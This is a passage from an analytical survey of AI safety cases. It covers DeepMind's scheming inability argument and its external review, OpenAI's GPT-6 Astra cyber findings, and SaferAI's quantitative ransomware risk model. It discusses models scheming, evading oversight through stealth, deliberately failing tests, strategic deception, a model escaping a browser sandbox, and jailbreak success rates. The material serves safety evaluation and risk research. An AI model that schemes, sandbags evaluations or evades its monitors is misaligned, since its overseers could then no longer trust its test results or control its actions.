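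The method also usually gives a lower result when a developer splits one vague claim into five careful ones, because there are more numbers to multiply. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual corrections for this, but the result then depends on who makes them. They advise using the totals only for comparisons, such as finding the weakest part of an argument. In the example above, raising the 60% claim to 90% would multiply the overall confidence by 1.5, while raising the 90% claim to 99% would multiply it by only 1.1. Nuclear regulators ended up using risk estimates in much the same way.

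A second line of argument for the same claim can raise confidence. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is. But if both rely on the same test results, a flaw in those results can undermine both.

Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 13 took a negative view of such numerical methods and only one took a positive view. An alternative is to count the defeaters the developer has resolved, such as six of the template's eight. The count is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether the remaining two are trivial or fatal to the argument.

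In the final stage of Assurance 2.0, someone has to judge how likely a leftover doubt is to lead to harm, and how bad the harm would be, before accepting it. Here the doubt was whether monitoring would catch a new kind of attack in time. Nobody can describe such attacks in advance, which is why the template relies on monitoring and also why nobody can say much about their probability.

### The objection from safety engineers

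Feakins and colleagues argued in March 2026 that work on AI safety cases, including this template, neglects the steps that normally come before the argument. Safety engineers first identify the hazards, then assess the probability and severity of harm, reduce the risks they can, and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The safety case explains and justifies these steps. Without that work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

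Feakins and colleagues find the choice of hazards in AI safety cases inconsistent. Clymer and colleagues, for example, define a catastrophe as harm on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm. An engineer would normally record the hazard first and assess its severity afterwards.

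They also object that Goemans and colleagues attach evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument in between. This objection seems right, because evidence that a company has a monitoring team doesn't show that the team would notice an attack in time or that managers would act on the warning. Barrett and colleagues had filled in some of the missing steps a year earlier, and each of those steps needed 99.3% confidence.

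The broader criticism is a little too strong, because Goemans and colleagues recommend STPA and FMEA for checking the list of dangers, and Clymer and colleagues built their framework on FMEA. But neither paper contains a full hazard analysis of a real model. The sketch by Feakins and colleagues doesn't either, since it starts from two dangerous events chosen as examples. Feakins and colleagues also expect many of the numerical methods of safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI, so they are mainly arguing for better lists of dangers.

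### Can developers still claim inability?

Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as strong for 2024 models but weak for more capable ones. They expected that any AI able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous skills. The inability argument stopped holding for cybersecurity within about two years.

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as having "High" cyber capability. In September, it concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical". A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. In expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra escaped the protections of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI had said earlier that it could not rule out this level of skill. An inability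 argument requires the developer to show that the skill is absent, so that statement was already enough to defeat one.

OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra therefore rests on safeguards and on training the model to behave well. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give someone a 59% chance of at least one success. This is why OpenAI adds further safeguards, such as misuse-screening programs and tighter limits on suspicious accounts.

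The AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped write the template, has reached similar findings. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

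Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, well within the $1,000 and several weeks that the template gives its non-expert. The article also notes that a real company might be harder to break into, because no security team was defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the model. But the template's claim is about the model without safeguards, so this was the right test for an inability argument.

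OpenAI could still make the narrower argument that GPT-6 Astra can't carry out attacks as difficult as the "Elite" challenges in Irregular's hardest set of tests, since it solved none of them. This would help only if the attacks the model can carry out were tolerable. Developers can also still make inability arguments about weaker models and other dangers, as Google DeepMind has done for scheming.

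Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, especially depend on arguing inability, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't take the model offline within seven days, or ever. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, though neither model could complete the hardest one. AISI had estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber skills, and it thinks the gap has broadly held. If it continues to hold, an open-weight model with the skills of GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027.

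## Google DeepMind's scheming safety case and its outside review

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), makes an inability argument about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developer did not intend. It applies the argument to Gemini 2.5 Pro as used inside the company. In April 2026, an outside team, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, reviewed the argument claim by claim in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

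### The argument and the tests

Phuong and colleagues did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro has no hidden goals, which would be much harder. They assumed that it might have some and argued that it still could not cause severe harm. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
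2. The model lacks that level of stealth, or it lacks basic situational awareness.

Stealth is a model's ability to get around oversight. Situational awareness is its ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it is running in. The argument is that severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks at least one of them, so severe harm cannot happen. The logic is valid, so any mistake has to be in the premises.

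Phuong and colleagues based the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model watched at least as closely would need to match those people's skill to succeed. For the situational awareness requirement, they cited a consensus among experts.

The "or" in the second premise helps the developer a lot. Suppose the developer is 70% confident that the model lacks stealth and 70% confident that it lacks awareness. If the two judgements are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one is right. But if a model could do severe harm with either skill alone, the developer would have to show that it lacks both, and confidence would fall to 49%. The test results are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the first premise.

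DeepMind supported the second premise with eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. In one awareness test, a setting limits how much the model can write, and the model can finish its task only if it notices the limit and changes it. In one stealth test, the model plays a customer support agent who could work faster by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks on it.

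Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly overall. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows that the next major model solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests that Google ran. The report describes Gemini 3 Pro's performance as broadly similar to that of the 2.5 models.

Google relied on these scores when outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google judged severe harm "very unlikely" because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. This judgment is a probability expressed in words, based mainly on a list of two skills a dangerous model would need.

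### What the reviewers found missing

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them had helped invent and that AISI's cyber template is based on. Some of their complaints are about that method's format, which DeepMind had not set out to follow, but the main ones would matter in any format.

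Phuong and colleagues did not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. A company can reasonably not want to set that threshold alone, but a reviewer needs one to check the claim. Barrett and colleagues therefore set their own: a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

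The reviewers also found the setting unclear. The safety case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Chrome and Android that reach billions of people. The reviewers also could not tell whether the claim was about the model alone or about the model with its tools, stored memory and human supervisors.

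The reviewers found no hazard log, no limit on acceptable risk and no estimate of the remaining risk. Phuong and colleagues described three threats (sabotage of code, research and decisions) but did not argue that the list was complete. They listed many weaknesses in their safety case, such as the possibility that a model could act too fast for human supervisors, but did not say how likely each weakness was to matter or why the remaining risk was acceptable.

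The reviewers could not tell whether any safety case covered a person misusing a model that is also scheming. That combination fell under two categories of Google's safety policy at the time, which separated misuse, AI that speeds up AI research, and misalignment. The reviewers also could not tell whether the scheming safety case covered harm from honest mistakes.

It was unclear what the safety case was for. Google cited it in the model's public documentation, but the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the reviewers studied, calls its misalignment levels illustrative and doesn't tie them to criteria for accepting risk. The reviewers judged the argument by the standard for a deployment decision. That standard would be harsh for a research exercise, but it looks fair given that Google later relied on the same reasoning for Gemini 3 Pro. The reviewers also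 praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

Timing is a practical difficulty for reviews like this. Phuong and colleagues expected their argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, and a three-month review would use up most of that time. But the reviewers noticed many of the gaps on a first reading, and thought that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing documents.

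### Testing the list by writing another one

Barrett and colleagues drew up their own list of pathways to severe harm, because a reader who starts from the developer's list tends to check its entries and overlook what is missing. They then asked whether each pathway required the two skills DeepMind had tested.

| Pathway | Does it need situational awareness? | Does it need stealth? |
|---|---|---|
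| A misaligned model deliberately weakens safeguards, and a later model takes advantage | Probably | Generally not, though it would help |
| Staff rely on AI so heavily that they lose the ability to supervise it | No | No |
| A misaligned model causes severe harm directly | Yes, but perhaps less than DeepMind assumed | Yes, but perhaps less than DeepMind assumed |
| An employee's mistake lets a model cause severe harm | No, though it would help | No, though it would help |

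The second and fourth pathways don't require a misaligned model, so they don't contradict a claim about scheming. They do show that DeepMind's tests can't rule out severe harm from AI in general.

The other two pathways do bear on scheming. The reviewers argue that people cannot closely check the volume of work that AI produces, so a model may need less stealth than an employee would. They also argue that a company may give a model the information that DeepMind assumed the model would have to work out. Both points are plausible, and Phuong and colleagues had conceded something close to the first. But the reviewers support them with reasoning rather than tests, and they rate the pathways in terms like "low-to-moderate plausibility". Their list shows that DeepMind's first premise needs more support, but it does not show how often the premise would be wrong.

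Comparing two lists can also give a rough idea of how many pathways both have missed. Software engineers sometimes use the overlap between two inspections to estimate the number of undiscovered defects. Suppose one team lists 10 pathways, another team working separately lists 12, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's pathways. If its 12 pathways are also 60% of all pathways, there are about 20 in total. The teams have listed 16 between them, so about 4 are missing.

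This estimate is usually too low, because some dangers are obvious to everyone and others occur to nobody. It also requires two lists at the same level of detail. DeepMind's three threats and the reviewers' four broad pathways are too general to count this way, but a developer and a reviewer with detailed hazard logs could try it.

### Do CrowdStrike and Knight Capital refute the argument?

DeepMind's stealth requirement depends on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues looked for counterexamples and emphasised two.

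On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. The reviewers put the estimated cost in Britain alone at $2 billion or more, although the headline of the article they cite gives the figure as "up to £2.3bn". On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike failure probably meets the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half that amount, so it is not an example of severe harm by their own definition.

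In both cases, a harmful change went through the normal process, the usual controls failed to stop it, and nobody was hiding anything. The CrowdStrike outage therefore contradicts DeepMind's claim about humans as worded, at least if a loss of a few billion dollars counts as severe. It might not count if severe harm has to "significantly harm humanity".

But both incidents were accidents, and the safety case concerns a model that might cause harm on purpose. Companies make so many software changes that a few disasters will get through by chance. Suppose one change in ten million is both disastrous and missed by everyone who checks it. An industry that makes ten million changes a year will have about one disaster a year, although hardly any employee will ever cause one. A misaligned model could not rely on chance, so it would need enough technical skill and situational awareness to know which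 change would do great damage. It would also need stealth. How much is uncertain, but the accidents suggest that the level required could be well below that of the most skilled humans.

The review mentions a closer parallel only in passing, in its appendix. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on bets that one of its traders had concealed. The trader was covertly pursuing aims that his employer did not share, which is roughly what scheming means for a model. Phuong and colleagues could reply that he must have been one of the rare people with exceptional stealth. But if success alone proves exceptional stealth, the requirement is true by definition and gives no guidance on how hard the tests should be.

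Part of DeepMind's argument still holds without the stealth requirement. If a misaligned model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm, a model that lacks it can't cause that harm. In the example above, confidence would fall from 91% to 70%, because the developer could no longer rely on the model's lack of stealth if the awareness tests were wrong.

The broader version of the claim is harder to defend. In its diagram of the argument, DeepMind claims that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, without mentioning scheming. The reviewers understood from DeepMind that this omission was deliberate, because its researchers expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to the broader claim, since a model with no hidden goals could also write a faulty update that everyone approves.

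### How much the test results prove

Two of the reviewers used confirmation theory to judge how strongly the test results support DeepMind's conclusions. For each claim, they asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. The ratio of those two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence:

strength = P(results, if the claim is true) / P(results, if the claim is false)

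Suppose a model without situational awareness fails a certain test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 5% of the time. A failure is then 19 times as likely if the model lacks awareness, so someone who was 50% confident that it lacks awareness would become 95% confident after seeing it fail. But an aware model might also fail because it gives up too soon or uses its tools badly. If an aware model fails half the time, the ratio is only 1.9, and confidence rises to about 66%.

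The tests also overlap. Barrett and colleagues found that nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one problem, in which the model has to realise that it must change a settings file, and they counted about three distinct tests. If a model failed eleven independent tests with a ratio of 1.9 each, even odds that it lacked awareness would rise to more than 1,000 to 1. With three tests, they would rise to about 7 to 1.

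The reviewers chose not to publish numbers like these, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the results were not independent. They used five verbal grades instead, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on these tests, but only weak support to the claim DeepMind's argument depends on, that the model lacks the skills in real use. Of the five stealth tests, the reviewers thought two provided meaningful evidence for DeepMind's claim and two provided weak evidence against it. In one of the two that counted against it, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

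The two reviewers found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they wrote that its outputs "were not directly useful". They recommend it to others only if time permits. Their grades show why a low score may mean little, but a decision-maker can't combine "moderate" and "weak" into a judgement about whether to deploy.

The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not ruled out the possibility that a model fails tests on purpose. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google searched its test records for deliberate failure and found none, but it did find several cases in which the model recognised that it was in an artificial environment. This fits another of the reviewers' objections, that the awareness tests measure a model's behaviour and may miss awareness that doesn't show in it.

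The reviewers also doubted that any set of behavioural tests could be enough. They noted that engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the usual statistical rule, showing this by testing alone would take about three billion realistic trials without a failure. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at each challenge. DeepMind's claim that the model lacks a skill takes fewer trials to support than a claim about a failure rate, but only if failing the tests shows that the skill is missing.

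### Inclination, oversight and Google's later policy

An inability argument leaves out how likely the model is to scheme. The chance of severe harm from scheming depends on whether the model has harmful goals and acts on them, whether it has the skills to succeed, and whether oversight fails to stop it. Assuming the worst about the model's goals is cautious as long as the claim about its skills is well supported. If that claim is doubtful, the developer also needs evidence about goals and oversight.

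Researchers have begun to collect evidence about the model's inclinations. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Gram, an automated system that starts from 17 scenarios and places a model in simulated coding and research jobs to see whether it commits sabotage. The reviewers considered the lack of evidence about oversight one of the safety case's main gaps. The stealth requirement assumes that supervisors would catch a less skilled model, but Phuong and colleagues did not specify who would check the model's work, how quickly they could step in or who could shut it down.

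The published review contains no reply from DeepMind to these criticisms. Google's revised *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review, addresses some of the same problems, although Google did not present it as a response. The revision makes stealth and situational awareness a "tracked" capability level. Once a model reaches that level, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company, and may consider the model's inclinations and the defences against the model. The level requires only enough stealth to get round "basic oversight mechanisms", which sounds like a lower bar than matching the most skilled humans. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has a separate section on loss of control that includes an overall risk assessment and a list of key assumptions.

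Under the revised policy, Google still considers a model an acceptable risk if it stays below every capability level, because it should lack the skills to contribute much to serious harm. Google therefore still relies on a claim about which skills are necessary for such harm when it decides which models' goals and oversight to examine more closely.

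## Putting probabilities on AI risks: cyberattack models and an adapted nuclear method

An inability argument covers a model's skills but not how much harm people could do with them. The question of harm has become harder to avoid, because by late 2026 several AI models had cyber skills that developers could once rule out. In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method for estimating that harm numerically.

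### SaferAI's six steps

AI companies usually set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that this ignores who would misuse the model, whom they would attack and how the attack would lead to harm. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The researchers' categories for cyberattacks give 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are realistic, mostly common already, and likely to change with AI.
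2. Break each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each one tries per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for a baseline world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose a measure of AI skill. For now this means benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
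6. Combine the answers, with their uncertainty, into an estimate of yearly damage.

The calculation at the centre of the method is a product:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The Reactor Safety Study used a similar calculation, but its team had records of broken pumps and valves. Criminals rarely publish their failures.

The researchers also have to decide how finely to divide an attack. Small steps are easier to estimate, and they show where a safeguard would help most. But an expert who gives one broad estimate may allow for routes that nobody has listed, and dividing the attack into detailed steps loses that benefit. Experts may also picture different versions of each small step, so that their combined estimates don't describe any attack that could really happen.

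### A ransomware gang and a medium-sized company

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading nation-state. It lists every input for one of them, a ransomware attack.

A gang of about ten criminals with about $1 million in resources attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. The gang uses ransomware (software that locks a victim's files) supplied by a larger criminal operation. It breaks in through a known software flaw that the company has not fixed, copies the company's data and then locks its systems. It demands money both to unlock the files and to keep the data private.

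To estimate how many such gangs exist, the researchers started with about 700 gangs and individuals working with the large ransomware operations. They assumed that roughly 200 of these were ten-person gangs, that 40% of those gangs attacked companies of this size, and that 40% of the gangs that did so both stole and locked data. About 29% of ransomware attacks begin with a software flaw, and applying that share left about 10 gangs.

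These inputs are uncertain. The second 40%, for example, came from a source that found a second form of extortion in 41% of attacks. Three other sources found data theft in 83% to 96% of cases, though it was unclear how many of those attackers also locked files. Using 90% instead of 40% would give 21 gangs and double the estimated damage.

The researchers estimated the number of attempted attacks per year in three ways. They got about 150 from a gang's working time, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a gang might need to stay motivated. They settled on 200, giving most weight to working time.

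The last two estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed. The researchers later put the success rate at 6.4%, which would raise the estimates to about 550 and 625, both above their stated range.

The researchers calculated the success rate from a series of steps in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. Each step's probability is the chance that it works if the previous step worked. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so the researchers thought there was a one-in-twenty chance that the true value lay below the range and the same chance that it lay above.

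| What the gang has to do | Most likely probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through the flaw | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run its own code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find the important files and systems | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Stay in contact with its software | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
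| Lock files and disable backups | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the middle column gives 6.4%. The result would range from 0.1% if every step were at the bottom of its range to 43% if every step were at the top. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but a shared mistake, such as overrating the defences of small companies, would bias all the steps in the same direction.

Many of these probabilities are judgements informed by loosely related data. For example, when estimating the probability for running code, the researchers knew that about half of companies had advanced detection software, but they didn't know whether those companies were small. They reasoned that understaffed security teams would miss some alerts, and chose an estimate of 50% with a wide range.

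The remaining inputs are simpler:

| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs of this kind | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack, counting victims who refuse as zero | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost of recovery per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

Ten gangs making 200 attempts each, with a 6.4% success rate, would carry out 128 successful attacks a year. At about $0.8 million each, the yearly damage comes to $102 million.

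Murray and colleagues checked this against reported ransom payments. Their inputs imply that each gang member brings in about $210,000 a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they assumed to be in the business brought in that much, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. The reported worldwide total for 2024 was $813 million. This agreement supports the choice of 200 attempts, since 550 would imply about $1.7 billion. But the check does not test the number of gangs, because it uses income per person. It also leaves out recovery costs, which make up 80% of the estimated damage.

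### From test scores to probabilities

The researchers used two benchmarks to estimate how AI would change these inputs. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Experts saw five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they imagined an AI that could reliably solve it and everything easier, but usually failed at anything harder. They then estimated, for example, the probability that a gang with full access to that AI would get into a company's network.

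The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave 50 sets of answers, one for each of ten inputs at each of five levels of difficulty. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in a session led by experienced forecasters and answered again. This form of expert elicitation, the IDEA protocol, aims to reduce overconfidence and let experts learn from one another without forcing them to agree.

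Some of the questions were hard for the experts to answer. For example, the researchers used Cybench scores to estimate how often victims would pay a ransom, although neither benchmark tests negotiation. They reasoned that Cybench's cryptography tasks gave some indication of how well a gang could lock files. Many of the experts struggled to infer a probability from the benchmark, and this was one of the probabilities they disagreed about most.

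The experts also disagreed about whether technical skill limited the gangs. Some thought AI would save so much time that each gang would attack more often. Others thought gangs already held back to avoid police attention. One expert noted that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation is getting accepted. LockBit, a large operation, had asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit. An AI that writes better attack code would not remove that barrier.

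The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no such limit.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts whose best guesses were further from the group average gave wider uncertainty ranges. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were far from their colleagues and still confident. These correlations don't show who was right, because the whole group could be wrong. One expert gave an AI-assisted value three times lower than the baseline, perhaps because they had overlooked the baseline figure.

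Even with perfect expert answers, someone has to match a real AI to one of the imagined ones, and AI models do not solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best agent on BountyBench had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in the researchers' list of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. These positions add up to 113 and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually solved two of those 14 and three much harder ones. The researchers call the procedure imperfect, and it is hard to say whether it makes the agent look stronger or weaker than it was.

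### Language models as estimators

Expert elicitation for one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cybersecurity, and by then a new AI may be out. The researchers therefore used human experts only for the ransomware model described above. For the other eight, they asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented specialists, such as a malware engineer and a network defender. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible ones.

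On the ransomware model, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of how much AI would raise the total risk was more than ten times the language model's.

The five invented specialists also agreed with one another more than the real experts did. This may not mean that their answers were reliable, because a single language model playing five parts will tend to make the same mistakes in each. The language model also sometimes predicted less added risk from a more capable AI, even though it had been told that this AI could do everything the weaker one could.

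In earlier tests, Murray and colleagues found that a language model's estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks and responded sensibly when the researchers changed the attacker's skill or the target's defences. The model's reasoning closely matched that of one of two groups of human experts. These are tests of consistency, and nobody has yet compared the estimates with how often real attackers succeed when they use AI.

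### Combining the estimates

The researchers put each scenario into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on others. In the ransomware network, the two benchmark scores are at the top. Arrows lead from them to the number of gangs, the number of attempts, the probabilities of the steps and the damage, and from there to the total. When a new AI comes out, someone can enter its scores and get a new total without going back to the experts.

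The total is a range, calculated by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each input from a curve fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values together. It does this 100,000 times and records how often each total comes up. Using only one expert's values in each run matters because someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about all of them. If the computer mixed experts within a run, high and low guesses would cancel out and the range would look too narrow.

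The table gives the results for the ransomware gang, based on the language model's estimates. "AI of late 2025" means the best systems available in October 2025.

| | AI of late 2025: most likely value (range) | AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks used: most likely value (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
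| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.70 million ($0.28–1.84 million) | $0.76 million ($0.38–1.53 million) |
| Total damage per year | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

The $103 million figure for the AI of late 2025 is not directly comparable to the $102 million baseline, so their closeness doesn't show that AI added almost nothing. The baseline multiplies the most likely value of each input, while the table gives the most common result of the random draws. Multiplying many uncertain numbers produces mostly small results and a few enormous ones, so the most common result falls well below the product of the most likely inputs.

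Multiplying the most likely AI-assisted inputs in the same way as the baseline gives a fairer comparison. The success rate is then 11% instead of 6.4%, and the yearly damage is about $260 million, two and a half times the baseline. With an AI that solves the hardest tasks, the damage is about $590 million, nearly six times the baseline. These figures are only a rough guide, because Murray and colleagues warn that a product of most likely values is not a sound measure of total risk.

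With the AI of late 2025, total damage is about 2.5 times as high, because there are 1.2 times as many gangs, each making 1.08 times as many attempts, with 1.7 times the success rate and 1.12 times the damage per successful attack. In a failure listing, a developer could truthfully write that AI does not double any of these factors, and a reader might not notice that together they more than double the total damage.

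The ranges are so wide that they mostly overlap. With the AI of late 2025, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, and a total of $500 million would be plausible for either level of AI. The researchers found that no single input explained most of this uncertainty, so better data on any one input would not narrow the range much.

The AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The researchers attributed part of the drop to a flaw in the language model's estimates. The ranges it gave were narrower and more even than the baseline ranges, which removed some of the rare, very large losses that had raised the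 baseline average.

They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and suggest using the estimates to set priorities, for example by comparing how much AI helps with each step.

### What the estimates leave out

All nine scenarios have human attackers, so none covers an AI agent that breaks into a system on its own, as agents did in the incident involving Hugging Face. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours attacks that are already common, and argue that new kinds will probably make up only a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be reasonable for ordinary crime, but it is weaker for rare disasters, where a single new kind of attack could account for more of the risk than all the familiar ones.

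A method that compares against a baseline has particular trouble with new attacks. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor for AI's help still gives zero. Someone therefore has to guess the number of attackers, with no past attacks to base it on.

Bayesian networks can account for unlisted routes with a standard addition called a leak term. If an attacker can get in by two independent routes, with probabilities of 20% and 10%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%. Adding a 5% chance of getting in by some unlisted route raises the total to 1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 32%. The leak term serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's line for "other" scenarios. The researchers set it to zero for simplicity, so their totals cover only the routes they listed.

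The network also leaves out links between its inputs, which causes errors. If attacks succeed more often, more criminals will probably take them up, but the network does not connect the number of gangs to the success rate.

The steps of an attack are also related, because a company that fails to stop one step is likely to be bad at stopping the next. Suppose each step succeeds 80% of the time against weak companies and 40% of the time against strong ones, and half of companies are weak. The first step then succeeds 60% of the time. If it succeeds, the company is probably weak, and the second step's chance of success rises to 67%. Experts are supposed to allow for this when they estimate each step's chance of success assuming the previous step worked. But much of the baseline data comes from surveys of companies in general, not of companies that have already let an intruder in.

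If testers fail to bring out an AI's full skill, or the AI hides it, every input that depends on a benchmark score will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a testing mistake, if they included it, "would dominate any other parameter". Adding more scenarios that use the same scores would not protect against this common-cause failure, because the same mistake would affect them too.

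Other simplifications are easier to correct. The estimates assume that attackers can use all of an AI's skills, whatever safeguards its developer has added. The researchers suggest including a factor for safeguards, since the added risk would be lower if they blocked, for example, half of attackers. The estimates also leave out improvements that defenders might make with AI. And because an attack counts only if every step succeeds, a gang that steals data but fails to lock any files is counted as doing no damage, although such gangs do extort money.

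The ranges also describe uncertainty about the average year, so they do not show how bad an unusually bad year could be, which matters most to someone worried about catastrophe. Murray and colleagues recommend analyzing extreme losses separately.

The nine scenarios also don't add up to the total risk from an AI. To compare one of them with a risk threshold, someone has to estimate its share of the total. If a developer would tolerate an extra $10 billion a year in cyber losses, and this kind of ransomware attack accounts for 1% of the total, its share of the limit would be $100 million. The 1% is another guess, and it matters as much as any of the others. At 3%, the share would be $300 million.

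### Bands instead of point values

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) also start from nuclear PRA but change more of it. They compare assessing an AI model to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running, because the AI model may fail in ways its designers never considered. An AI model also has no separate parts to examine one by one.

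In their framework, "PRA for AI", assessors therefore search for hazards by examining aspects of the AI system, including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects and its affordances, meaning what it can reach or act on. For an AI agent at a bank, for example, they might start with its access to the payment system and ask what harm could follow, whether through a criminal's instructions, a mistake or the agent's own aims. They trace pathways from the system to harms in society and from harms back to the system.

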